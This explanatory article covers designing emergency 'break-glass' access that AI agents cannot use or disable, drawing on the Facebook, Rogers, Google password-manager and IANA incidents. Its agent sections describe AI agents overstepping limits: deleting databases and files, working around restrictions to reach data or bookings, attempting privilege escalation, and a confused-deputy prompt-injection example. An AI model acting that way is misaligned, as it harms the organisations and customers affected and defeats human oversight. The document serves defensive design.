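# Designing break-glass access that autonomous agents cannot reach or disable

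## What emergency access is for, and what changes when agents are administrators

Break-glass access, also called emergency access, is a reserved, closely watched way for people to regain control of a computer system when normal access fails. That can happen when the login service goes down, an administrator saves a rule that locks out every administrator, or an intruder takes over the accounts that could fix the problem. Its designers had human administrators in mind, but companies now also give administrator permissions to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running commands and calling services. An agent with enough permissions can damage emergency access along with the rest of the system.

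### The ordinary way in, and how it closes

Suppose an engineer needs to enlarge a database that her company runs on computers rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. She opens the provider's administration page, which sends her to her company's identity provider, the service that checks who someone is and lets them sign in to other systems. The identity provider checks her password and a second factor, usually a phone prompt or a small hardware key, and issues a token, a short-lived digital pass. The cloud provider accepts the token and lets her take on a role, a named set of permissions. With that role she sends her request to the control plane, the part of a cloud service that creates, changes and deletes resources. A separate part answers customers' queries and may keep doing so while the control plane is down.

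This arrangement, in which one system trusts another's sign-in, is called federation. *Break glass access*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services, recommends it for all human access and strongly discourages separate cloud accounts with their own passwords, except for emergency accounts. With federation, a company can cut off a departing employee's access in one place. But an employee can also be locked out if any one of several things fails: her phone, the network, the identity provider, the trust setting between the two systems, the role or the control plane.

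Outages are the most obvious reason companies need emergency access. Microsoft's guidance on emergency accounts for Entra, its identity provider, gives the example of a cell-network failure that stops calls and text messages from reaching administrators who registered no other second factor. A company can also lose access when the last person with the top role leaves and someone later disables that person's account in the company's own directory. AWS also plans for a disaster in which a company loses its whole cloud team or identity team.

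A wrong policy can do the same damage even when every machine is working. Many companies keep administrator rights dormant until an approver activates them. Microsoft describes what happens if every top administrator's rights are dormant and the list of approvers is empty. The system falls back on active administrators as approvers. Because there are none, nobody can approve anyone, even though each setting looks prudent on its own.

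AWS lists both an outage and a security incident at the identity provider as grounds for emergency access. During a security incident, the login system may work normally but let in an intruder. Both cases call for a way in that does not rely on the identity provider to verify who is logging in.

### The usual pattern

AWS traces the name to breaking the glass to pull a fire alarm. A closer parallel is the small green box beside a door with a magnetic lock. The University of Manchester's *Fire Safety* (2007), a circular to staff, explains that breaking the glass releases the magnet when the mechanism has failed with the door shut. The term had reached computing by 2004, when the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass*, a white paper from the medical imaging industry, applied it to medical devices and information systems whose operators could not sign in normally.

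Hospitals also use the phrase more loosely. The American Medical Association describes a "break-the-glass" function in patient-record software that requires staff to sign in again and state a reason before opening a restricted chart. Compliance staff track the access. Nothing has failed in such a case, and use of the function can become so common that a reviewer can learn very little from it. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves.

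The pattern for cloud systems is stricter, and Microsoft and AWS agree on most of it. The company creates at least two emergency accounts outside its usual identity provider, so that losing one does not lock it out. Microsoft prefers accounts that belong to no individual and use a different sign-in method from the everyday one, typically a hardware security key. The company stores the keys in fireproof safes in separate places, and only a few people may fetch them. AWS describes a further step, in which one trusted person has the password and another has the hardware key. This is an example of separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive action so that no person or program can complete it alone.

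Any sign-in to such an account alerts other administrators. A review team then determines whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and checks the logs to see what the person did. Afterwards, the company replaces any credentials exposed in the emergency and seals the new ones. Microsoft also recommends a drill at least every 90 days, in which staff sign in, perform an administrative task and confirm that the alert fires. It recommends changing the combinations on the safes regularly and whenever someone with access leaves.

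### Two tests for a recovery path

The sealed key is only one part of a recovery path, which is everything required to regain control or restore data. The other parts are a network route, a login service that accepts the key, the people and the backups. A company with agents can rely on its recovery path if the path passes two tests.

An emergency access path passes the *availability test* if it works when everything else is down, including things that nobody counts as part of the system, such as the chat tool engineers use to find each other and the internal web page that holds the emergency instructions. Paths often fail because of a circular dependency, in which a repair tool needs the system it is meant to repair. The remedy is an out-of-band channel, which does not depend on that system. A usable standard from Microsoft is that a device used for emergency sign-in should have at least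 two network paths with no common way of failing, such as the building's wireless network and a mobile carrier.

An emergency access path passes the *reach test* if no agent can use, change, delete or block any part of it. An agent could use the path by finding the credential and signing in. It could change the path by editing the rule that exempts the emergency account from sign-in restrictions, or it could delete the account or the backups. Blocking the path takes the least effort, since changing one firewall rule may be enough.

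Permissions also chain. An agent may have no rights over the emergency account but still be able to edit the code of a deployment pipeline, the automated process that puts new software into service. If the pipeline has rights over the account, the agent in effect has them too. An emergency access path is reachable if any such chain leads to any part of it, so a full audit has to trace each permission through all the further access it gives. A chain stops only at a trust boundary, where administrators on one side have no power over the other.

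Some designers of agent systems already apply part of the reach test. In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026) describe how Microsoft engineers govern more than 20 agents that help run cloud networks. Their access rules let humans connect directly to a network device only in a break-glass emergency and never let agents do so. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes a broker program that checks a certificate before it carries out any change an agent requests. Human operators can override it with a signed emergency request, and the design's security proof still holds because agents have no access to the emergency credentials. However, the override goes through the broker, so it helps when some other service has failed, but the proposal offers no comparable route if the broker itself is down.

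Measures that help with one test can hurt with the other. Suppose a company prints its emergency password on a card and keeps it in a sealed envelope in a cabinet. No agent can read it, but after two years and an office move, nobody on the night shift can find it. The company then writes a script, stored with the rest of its code, that gives any engineer full administrator rights for an hour. Whoever is on call can now get in within a minute, but so can every agent that works on that code with an engineer's permissions. An agent tidying the folder could also delete the script without anyone noticing until the next emergency.

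Security specialists disagree about how to resolve this tension. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) calls standing emergency accounts "fundamentally flawed" and blames an account with standing access for a breach at Microsoft. It would remove all permanent rights from emergency accounts, so that their holders could only request temporary rights, and several people would have to approve each request. Microsoft's guidance instead recommends keeping the emergency account's rights permanently active. The critics are right about the danger, since an account with permanent rights is always worth stealing. But their remedy needs a working approval service and approvers who respond. Without these, everyone can be locked out, as in Microsoft's example of the empty approver list.

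Quorum approval requires at least *k* of *n* named approvers to consent to an action. If each of three approvers answers the phone nine times in ten, independently of the others, a two-of-three rule succeeds about 97% of the time and a three-of-three rule only 73%. In an outage that takes the phones down, the approvers are no longer independent, and both figures are far too high. AWS's practice of giving the password to one person and the hardware key to another requires a second person's consent without any approval service, though the two people still have to find each other.

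### When the administrator is an agent

Governments advise against making agents administrators. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Organizations are making agents administrators anyway, and the differences between agents and human administrators directly affect recovery.

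The most obvious change is speed. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026) reports that a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, another allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. The usual break-glass pattern relies on an alarm, which protects a system only if someone can respond before the harm is complete. When an agent causes the harm, an alert to somebody's phone is mostly a record of what has already happened, though it is still useful for the review.

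Agents also read a great deal. To fix a fault, an agent may open configuration files, logs and old scripts, where people leave passwords and access keys. A key in a forgotten file used to be somewhat protected because people found it tedious to search for, but an agent that searches a whole code repository during an ordinary task can find it.

Agents often act with a person's permissions. If an agent uses an engineer's token, the logs show her name unless the company marks such actions separately, and an alarm that looks for unfamiliar users won't go off. Malik and colleagues address this by giving every request a compound identity. A request goes through only if the person's permissions, the agent's own narrower role and the circumstances (an open incident, for example) all allow it. Their agents can read widely but cannot change the network directly, so they hand changes to fixed, pre-approved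 scripts. The team reports no unauthorized changes in eight months. It also concedes a weakness that matters for recovery: the agents are hard to use after hours because the person must have an active session.

Others may not have made much progress on these problems. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public basic questions, such as how to handle delegation from a person to an agent, and how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. NIST has since published a summary of the replies and invites further comments on a rolling basis on its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page.

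The last difference is the work itself. Booth and colleagues list software deployment and security operations among the likely uses of agents, and Microsoft's agents already work on networks. Other agents may look after the login system. A recovery path depends on these systems, and an agent working on them can break it by mistake. A human network engineer can too, but she makes only a few changes a day and may well remember why an odd-looking rule is there.

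### Three agents to plan for

*An agent that errs* has no harmful intent and no target. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are Windows file system entries that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere. What such an agent destroys depends on what its permissions happen to cover. Keeping the backups and the emergency accounts outside those permissions is therefore much better protection than hiding the emergency password, which does little here.

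*An agent that hostile input misleads* acts against a target the attacker chose. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Sometimes a plain request is enough. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of a patching agent with broad rights over company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security update and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider doesn't have permission to touch the logs, but the agent does, and it deletes them. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy. Someone who wants lasting damage would go for the logs, the backups and the emergency accounts first, so a company should assess what an agent can reach as though a capable intruder had all of its permissions.

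*An agent that works around restrictions* pursues its assigned task in a way its user never approved. The Directorate's example is an agent told to maximize uptime that turns off security updates to avoid restarts. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small real case that came to light in August 2026. An assistant got past the limits of an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes early, and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which the company's model worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee, with minimal real-world impact.

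An emergency account is unusually useful to such an agent because the account is exempt from the rules that stand in the agent's way. Telling the agent to leave the account alone is weak protection, since the Directorate warns that agents may bypass even system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. Malik and colleagues found that their agents regularly tried to call tools outside their assigned scope, and attributed this to the models hallucinating abilities they did not have. The team counted 47 attempts to gain extra privileges, all of which were blocked by software outside the agents that checked every call.

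## Facebook, 2021: the backup network failed along with the main one

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. About 3 billion people used the company's services, according to marketing figures that APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes* repeats with some skepticism. A mistake during routine maintenance brought down the main network, and the second network that engineers would have used to repair it was down too. No intruder or AI agent was involved.

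### How one command took the company offline

Facebook's account, published the next day, begins with the backbone, the company's private network of fiber-optic cables between its data centers. Large data centers store the data and do the heavy computing. Smaller facilities connect the backbone to the public internet, so a request from someone's phone reaches a small facility, then crosses the backbone to a large one.

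Engineers often take part of the backbone out of service to repair a cable or update a router, a machine that directs traffic. During one such job, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity shut down all its connections. Facebook's audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug in the tool let it through. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* reports that a company spokesman declined to say more about the tool. It also quotes the security researcher Fred Cohen, who thought the bug was irrelevant: "No single act should have this level of consequence."

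The data centers could no longer reach each other or the internet. A second failure then made the company impossible to find online. The small facilities also run name servers for the domain name system (DNS), which translate names such as facebook.com into the numeric addresses browsers need to connect. The rest of the internet can reach these name servers only while Facebook announces routes to their own numeric addresses through the Border Gateway Protocol.

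Facebook had programmed its name servers to withdraw these announcements whenever they could not reach the data centers. This is sensible when one site has a fault, because users' queries then go to the next nearest site. With the whole backbone down, every site failed the check and withdrew its routes. The name servers were still running and had the right answers, but users' queries could not reach them.

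All this happened within minutes. Krebs on Security (2021) cites a network analyst who timed the first routing change at 15:39 UTC. The routes to the name servers were gone by 15:58, according to ThousandEyes' *4 Reasons Facebook Went Down So Badly Last Week* (2021), and the name facebook.com did not work again until 21:20.

### Getting back in

Engineers could not reach the data centers over the usual network, and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. An out-of-band management network is meant for such failures. It is a smaller, separate network that connects to the control ports of routers and servers, so an engineer can log in to a router even when it has stopped carrying traffic. Facebook says its out-of-band access was also down but does not explain why.

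Outsiders have tried to explain the failure. ThousandEyes concluded that Facebook had no backup network, which contradicts the company's own statement. In *FB Outage AAR I*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Metz (2021) guessed that staff had no list of the network's numeric addresses and were relying on DNS to look them up. A later finding by the company, now called Meta, makes this guess plausible. Meta (2022) wrote that engineers forget DNS is a remote system that can fail, and that it was changing many of its tools to accept numeric addresses in an emergency. Cloudflare had a similar problem in 2025, when its emergency access depended on its own failed service.

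With both networks down, Facebook sent people to its data centers. Physical access is the last resort in most recovery plans, and here it worked, but slowly. The company says the data centers are hard to get into, and that the routers and other hardware are hard to modify even with physical access. Staff needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures before they could work on the machines.

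The New York Times, in a story reprinted by the NZ Herald, reported that digital badges had stopped working, so some employees could not enter offices and conference rooms. Security engineers told the paper that they could not get to server areas. According to an internal memo, Facebook sent a small team to the data center in Santa Clara, California, to try a "manual reset". Facebook's engineering account mentions no badges or broken locks, and attributes the delay to security measures that were working as designed. Both accounts could be true, since the badge reports are mostly about offices. There is better evidence that strong physical security slows the response to an emergency than that the outage also disabled the locks on the server rooms.

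Facebook defended the security measures that had slowed its recovery from its own error. It judged that much better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is a reasonable position for a social network, but a hospital or a phone company might find a six-hour outage less acceptable. Facebook could also send staff into its own data centers, whereas a business that rents its computers from a cloud provider usually has no right to enter the building.

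Agents strengthen the case for keeping a physical route, because an agent cannot walk into a server room and plug in a cable. An agent that administers the badge system could still block the route by locking people out, so the reach test applies to the door locks as well as the routers.

### What the drills had covered

When the backbone came back, engineers could not switch everything on at once. Individual data centers had cut their power use by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded the electrical systems and caused new crashes. Staff had practiced for this in what Facebook calls "storm" drills, in which they take a service, a data center or a whole region offline on purpose, then bring it back. The company credits these drills for a restart without further large failures. However, it had never run a drill that simulated losing the whole backbone, so its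 staff were much less prepared for the hours when nobody could log in than for the restart.

Meta has since built BellJar, a test system for this second problem. It gives an engineering team test machines that the team can cut off from almost everything outside the basic operating system. The team first runs its recovery procedure with all the company's services available, then gradually removes services until only those the procedure needs are left. Teams can rerun the test automatically with each new software release to catch dependencies that were added unnoticed. Meta found that a routine programming language upgrade had made some recovery tools depend on obscure services, and that permission checks had made emergency tools depend on the company's web front end.

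BellJar's emergency tools helped engineers recover from a failure in March 2025 (the date comes from @Scale, Meta's engineering conference). *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler, a program that starts and stops other programs across a data center. Through an oversight, the scheduler had come to manage the small database that held its own records. A faulty release made it stop programs it should have left running, including the database, and without the database the scheduler failed too. Engineers could not withdraw the release in the normal way because that required the scheduler. They moved users to other data centers, started a replacement scheduler with the BellJar tools and then undid the release.

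The backup network failed even though Facebook had spent years looking for circular dependencies. Lopreiato and colleagues conclude that having the tools was not enough. Engineers need them so rarely that Meta now makes teams practice with them regularly.

### Common-cause failure in numbers

When one event disables two systems that were supposed to back each other up, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Simple arithmetic shows that even a small overlap in what can disable the two systems makes losing both much more likely.

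Suppose the main network and the management network are each down 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are down together with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each network's failures come from causes that take down both. Each network then spends 0.1% of the time down for a shared reason and about 0.9% down for reasons of its own. The chance that both are down is roughly

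0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108,

or about once in 930. The pair is more than ten times worse than it looked, although neither network has become any less reliable.

If the two networks fail independently, the backup will be down during 1% of the main network's outages. If they share a tenth of their failures, that rises to almost 11%.

In the same example, if the company buys better equipment and halves each network's own failures, both networks go down together about once in 980, which is hardly an improvement. If it instead halves the shared failures, they go down together about once in 1,720. These rates are invented, and Facebook has published nothing from which to calculate real ones. But as long as shared causes account for most simultaneous failures, removing one of them will usually do more good than improving either network.

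### What the second network must not share

The outage at Rogers, a Canadian phone and internet company, on July 8, 2022 is better documented than Facebook's. The CRTC's *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report by consultants for Canada's telecommunications regulator, describes how staff deleted a filter from some routers. A flood of routing data then crashed the routers at the core of the network within minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service. The management network ran over the same core, so remote staff could not use it. The operations center had no link from another carrier. Staff also relied on Rogers phones to reach each other, and close to five hours into the outage the company had to send out SIM cards from its competitors. Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause.

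The first requirement is therefore that the backup network use a different carrier from the main one. APNIC's *Out-of-Band network design for service provider networks* (2024) describes a management network that has its own identity in the internet's routing system and uses connections bought from outside companies, so it stays reachable even if every device on the main network is off. Some sites also have a link through the main network, but only as a spare. Rogers has since built a physically separate management network with links from other carriers.

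Power is easy to overlook. If the management equipment shares a power supply and batteries with the routers, one electrical fault can shut down both. The APNIC design also connects the power controls to the management network, so that engineers can restart a stuck machine remotely. However, this also lets anyone who gets into the management network switch off the machines.

The network also needs a name service that does not run on the company's own systems. APNIC recommends a separate domain name hosted by a third party, citing the Facebook outage as the reason. A printed list of numeric addresses is a simple supplement, though somebody has to keep it current. In the same guide, APNIC recommends putting electronic door locks on the management network so that they keep working when the main network is offline.

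Login is harder to separate. A second network is useless if engineers must log in to it through the identity provider that has just failed. One option in the APNIC design puts the entry machines among the company's central servers, which also run its staff directory, so a company that copies it should check that engineers can still get in with those servers turned off. Local accounts and hardware keys would help, provided people can get at them (in 2012, Google had a recovery card locked in a safe).

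The last shared part is the tool that writes the configuration. Two networks can have different cables, carriers and batteries and still go down together because one tool sent both the same bad setting. At Meta, configuration files control nearly everything, including the emergency off switches, and Meta advises planning for when the configuration system's own configuration is broken.

### An agent that configures both networks

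Agents already do some of this work. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Confucius, a system of cooperating AI agents that Meta had used in network management for two years, with more than 60 applications. Others seem willing to follow. Desmond (2026), in *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role*, reports on a survey of 1,000 IT professionals by the network equipment maker Cisco.

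An agent with write access to both networks is a common cause of failure. If it misunderstands how a firewall rule works, it will probably make the same mistake on both. An attacker who tricks the agent with a malicious instruction also gains access to both. Suppose bad configuration causes half of each network's failures, and one agent applies every change to both networks at once. At the earlier rate of 1%, the chance that both networks are down together is about 1 in 200, however carefully the company chose its carriers.

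Automatic checks reduce the risk, but if the same checker approves changes to both networks, a flaw in it exposes both. Confucius works closely with Meta's existing tools for validating network changes, which is good practice. But Facebook's audit tool was also an automatic check, and a bug kept it from stopping the command that caused the 2021 outage.

Another safeguard is automatic rollback, in which a router returns to its previous settings unless the engineer confirms within a set time that she can still reach it. The CRTC report lists this among industry best practices but says it is unclear whether it would have helped at Rogers. Elegant Network's *How to Not Cut Off The Branch You're Sitting On* argues that a timer would have offered only "the illusion" of a solution at Facebook, because the damage appeared some time after the change. An agent that confirms its own change after a few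 seconds would also defeat the timer. Elegant Network prefers a redundant path that the change does not touch.

This means that an agent that can change the main network should not be able to change the management network. Many companies would find this awkward. In the APNIC design, the management network carries everyday automation as well as emergency access, and its firewall lets in tools such as Ansible, which applies settings to many machines at once. An agent that runs Ansible would therefore already have access to the management network. Doing the work by hand is hard at scale. Ciena, a supplier that helped Meta design a new management network, says a modern data center can have thousands of devices that need such a connection.

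A company could instead keep a much smaller emergency network, connected only to the few routers and login machines needed to restore everything else. Agents could keep using the large management network for daily work. People would maintain the small one, with credentials and a configuration tool that no agent can use. They would make changes to it on different days from changes to the main network.

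## Google, 2012: the recovery card was locked in a safe

The surest way to keep credentials out of agents' reach is to store them offline, in a safe that somebody has to open by hand. Google did this with the smart card that restarted its internal password manager. When the password manager failed in 2012, staff needed at least two hours and a power drill to use such a card.

### A restart that needed a card

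*The Intersection of Security and Reliability*, the opening chapter of Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (O'Reilly, 2020), describes the incident. Google employees used the password manager to store and share passwords for outside services that offered no better way to log in. One was the guest Wi-Fi password for the buses between Google's San Francisco Bay Area campuses. On September 27, 2012, the transportation team emailed thousands of employees that this password had changed, and many of them went to look it up.

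Google had built the password manager years earlier for a small group of system administrators. The main copy stopped responding under the load, and the traffic went to the second copy, which failed in the same way. An alert went to the on-call engineer in New York, who had never dealt with a failure of this service because it had run for five years without an outage. The engineer tried to restart it, not knowing that a restart required a smart card.

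A smart card is a plastic card with a chip that holds a secret. This one worked with a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores encryption keys and uses them without releasing them. Google kept the cards in safes at several offices around the world, but not in New York. A colleague in Australia could not open the safe there because the combination was in the password manager. Another colleague, in California, had memorized the combination of the safe there and fetched a card. The service still would not start, and the error message did not help.

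The engineers in Australia then drilled into their safe. That took an hour, and the cards inside produced the same error. After another hour, the team realized that the green light on the card reader did not mean the card was inserted correctly. They turned the card over and the service restarted.

The California card had been in a reader before anyone started drilling the safe, and it would presumably have worked the right way up. If so, a misleading light caused most of the delay, although the safe's combination is the more memorable detail and a textbook circular dependency.

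### The lock that failed on the internet's root key

In February 2020, staff at IANA, which manages the internet's central registries of names and numbers, also had to drill a safe. IANA holds the root key for DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that lets a computer looking up a name check that nobody has forged the answer. The signatures form a chain with the root key at the top. IANA keeps this key at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, it holds a filmed ceremony where people activate the key and sign the working keys for a coming quarter.

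APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by a participant, describes two safes in El Segundo. One contains a laptop and two HSMs, and the other contains deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate the HSMs. Seven people from outside the organization have the keys to the boxes, and activating an HSM requires three of their cards.

On February 11, the day before a ceremony, staff were replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer was retiring the old model. The first replacement went smoothly. At the second safe, the lock accepted the combination but the bolt did not move. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) lists the worries of the people in the room: whether someone had misdialed, how to avoid breaking the lock further and whether the locksmith's strength would hold out. The manufacturer's remedy was drilling, which the team expected to take a few hours.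 It took about 20, spread over two days, partly because it triggered the lock's defenses against burglars.

The ceremony began on the evening of February 15. Davies (2020) reports in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* that it was the first IANA had needed to reschedule in ten years. DNSSEC was never interrupted. The signatures were for April to June, so IANA had about seven weeks before it needed them, and it could have moved the ceremony to its duplicate site in Virginia. The card holders were harder to replace. Three of them had to be able to stay several extra days, and an attendee who wrote about the ceremony for APNIC left just in time for a postponed flight to Melbourne.

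A company cannot wait seven weeks during an outage. IANA's experience is good evidence that offline custody can survive a broken lock, but we can learn little from it about how fast such a system works in an emergency.

Two months later the pandemic stopped the card holders from traveling. IANA had spread them around the world so that they could not easily conspire, but Davies called that distance "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from this kind of threat. Four of the seven sent their credentials to stand-ins in Los Angeles and took part by video. IANA signed nine months of keys instead of three, in case it could not hold the next ceremony.

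A low quorum helps greatly here. If each of seven holders independently has a 50% chance of being able to come, at least three will come 77% of the time, but at least five will come only 23% of the time.

### What a safe keeps out

An agent may be able to reach the machines that run a live service's firewall rules and approval steps. But whatever permissions it gains, it can't remotely open a safe with a mechanical lock, provided that nobody has connected the lock to the building's network.

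Hardware-held credentials keep some of this protection while they are in use. A hardware security key never releases its private key, so an agent searching the company's files will not find it. At sign-in, the login service sends a random number, the device signs it after somebody touches the device, and the service checks the signature. But a successful sign-in leaves a token on the computer, and an agent running there could use it. Staff should therefore use the emergency key on a machine with no agents running on it.

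The device also works only if the login service accepts it. According to Google's *Incident affecting Admin Console* (2026), customers who used Google as their identity provider could not sign in with security keys or hardware passkeys for nearly 13 hours on April 10, 2026. A company whose emergency accounts all relied on signing in through Google with these devices could not have used any of those accounts during the outage.

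An agent with write access to Google's password manager could not have physically opened the safe in Australia, but it could have deleted the combination. An agent under an attacker's influence might also email an office manager and ask for the card. The reach test therefore covers the records about the safe and the instructions its keepers will accept.

IANA relies so heavily on physical custody that its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) gives the PIN for its smart cards, 11223344. The cards are useless without the HSM, and nobody can hold up a ceremony by forgetting the PIN. IANA worries most about undetected theft, since it can replace a key it knows was stolen. It keeps cards and backups in signed, numbered bags that show any tampering. A company can do the same with its emergency credentials at little cost.

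### Keeping the safe usable

A jammed safe can lock out its owners, so the remedy is to keep a second copy somewhere else. IANA keeps a complete working set at each of its two sites and does not use a new key until copies have reached both. Keeping cards in several places also helped Google, which could get one in California when it could not in Australia. But more sites cost more and give a thief more targets. Davies adds that if IANA rotated its ceremonies through more sites, each would go undisturbed for longer, allowing more time for tampering or decay. Two sites are probably enough for most companies, if one is close to the people on call.

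At least two people at each site should know the combination, because one of them may be on vacation. It is also sensible to keep a written copy, but not in a system that might need the safe's contents to restart. Two safes that each contain the other's combination create the same problem, unless someone remembers one of the combinations. Separation of duties also applies to the safe. At IANA's ceremonies, the person who opens the safe cannot use the contents alone.

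Credentials also go out of date while they are locked away. A company rule may force a password change every 90 days, a card's certificate may lapse, or someone may recycle the laptop that fits the card reader. IANA requires the people who hold parts of its backup key to prove once a year that they still have them. It also destroys retired keys so that nobody can steal an old copy or use one by mistake.

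The best way to find such problems is to open the safe regularly and use what is in it. IANA's staff do this from a written script several times a year, and they found the bad lock during maintenance, while the duplicate site was ready. Google's engineers had had no occasion to practice recovering their password manager. A drill that ended with somebody holding the card would have exposed the problem with the combination, but not the upside-down card. The drill has to be run with the password manager turned off and continue until someone restarts a test copy of the service. Google now runs a program called Disaster Recovery Testing, which regularly simulates failures of internal systems that teams must handle.

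The plan should also cover what happens if the key holders cannot come. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill the deposit boxes on camera if a deadline is close, so IANA can bypass its three-of-seven rule, but only slowly and in front of witnesses.

### Splitting a key among several people

A company may not want any one safe to contain a whole credential. It can split the credential using Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The method turns a secret into *n* shares, any *k* of which are enough to rebuild it, while *k* − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. This is better than cutting a password in half, which gives each holder half of the password and makes it unrecoverable if either half is lost. IANA uses a five-of-seven secret-sharing scheme for the key that protects its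 backups, so it can lose two shares and still recover the key.

The two-of-three version needs only a straight line. Two points determine a line, but countless lines pass through one point. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, chooses a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis (where *x* = 0) at the secret number, then gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line.

The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. So 13 becomes 2, and −5 becomes 6. If the secret is 7 and the random slope is 3, the line is

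*y* = 7 + 3*x* (mod 11).

At *x* = 1 this gives 10. At *x* = 2 it gives 13, which becomes 2, and at *x* = 3 it gives 16, which becomes 5. The three shares are (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5).

Suppose the second holder is unreachable and the other two meet. Between their points, *x* increases by 2 and *y* changes by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 6 ÷ 2 = 3. Subtracting the slope from the value at *x* = 1 gives the value at *x* = 0, which is the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

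The first holder knows only that the line passes through (1, 10). Each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any of the 11 slopes, so the share gives no evidence for one secret over another. This works only because the shares are remainders. Otherwise the second share would be (2, 13), and its holder could work out that the secret is odd, because 13 minus twice any whole number is odd. Real systems use a prime hundreds of digits or bits long, since anyone can guess a number from 0 to 10. For a larger *k*, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes *k* points to determine.

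The basic scheme does not detect mistakes. If the third holder misreads the 5 as a 6, the same steps give 1 instead of 7. The holders should test the rebuilt key on something harmless before they rely on it.

A more serious limit of secret sharing is that the whole secret exists on one computer when the dealer splits it, and again when the holders rebuild it. An agent that can run on that computer or install software on it can copy the secret, however many shares there are. IANA keeps its signing laptop in a safe and publishes the software it runs. A company can rebuild a backup key on a similar offline laptop. But somebody eventually has to type an emergency password into a connected machine, which is one reason to replace the password after every use.

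The scheme also doesn't protect the list of who holds the shares. An attacker who reads the list knows whom to deceive, and an agent that deletes it can leave the company unsure whom to call. A paper copy at each site solves the deletion problem, but a burglar could read it and learn who holds the shares.

### When the algorithm weakens

A key locked in a safe can still stop protecting a system if someone breaks the cryptography it relies on. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their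 own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

A software update can't give a key in a safe a new algorithm. Any company making the same move has to open its safes, issue new emergency keys and destroy the old ones. It also has to update every system that trusts the old keys, which can take much longer, though a single company has far fewer systems to update than the internet does. IANA introduced its latest root key in January 2025 and waited 21 months before signing with it, so that computers around the world could be updated to trust it. Even so, Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reports that an administrator's older servers could no longer look up signed names after the switch, and that email piled up. The next root key is due to use ECDSA, which is not post-quantum, so the plan may need to change.

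Shamir's scheme does not depend on any of these algorithms. Someone with too few shares cannot work out the secret, even with new mathematics or a faster computer, because every possible secret remains equally likely. But if the secret is a key for a weakened algorithm, the company still has to make a new key, split it and collect the old shares.

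## Microsoft Entra: emergency accounts and the limits on agent identities

A hardware key in a safe is useful only if some account accepts it. At a company that runs on Microsoft's cloud, that account is usually an emergency one in Entra, Microsoft's identity provider. Entra also holds the company's directory, which lists its users, groups, devices and applications. Anyone with the top role, Global Administrator, can change almost everything in the directory.

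Entra's separate identity type for AI agents, generally available since May 2026, cannot hold that role. Microsoft (2026) counts more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for managing them, but the limits apply only to agents that have the new type of identity. Even those agents can hold other roles that affect the recovery path.

### The reasons behind the guidance

Microsoft recommends that both emergency accounts exist only in the cloud. Many companies keep their main directory on their own servers and automatically copy its accounts into Entra. If someone disables an account in the original directory, the copy stops working too. An account created directly in Entra, under the onmicrosoft.com domain that Microsoft gives each customer, avoids this problem. Microsoft also advises companies to set up separate emergency access to their on-premises systems, so that neither route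 depends on the other. An Entra account cannot be used if Entra is down, and a company that also uses Amazon's cloud needs emergency roles there.

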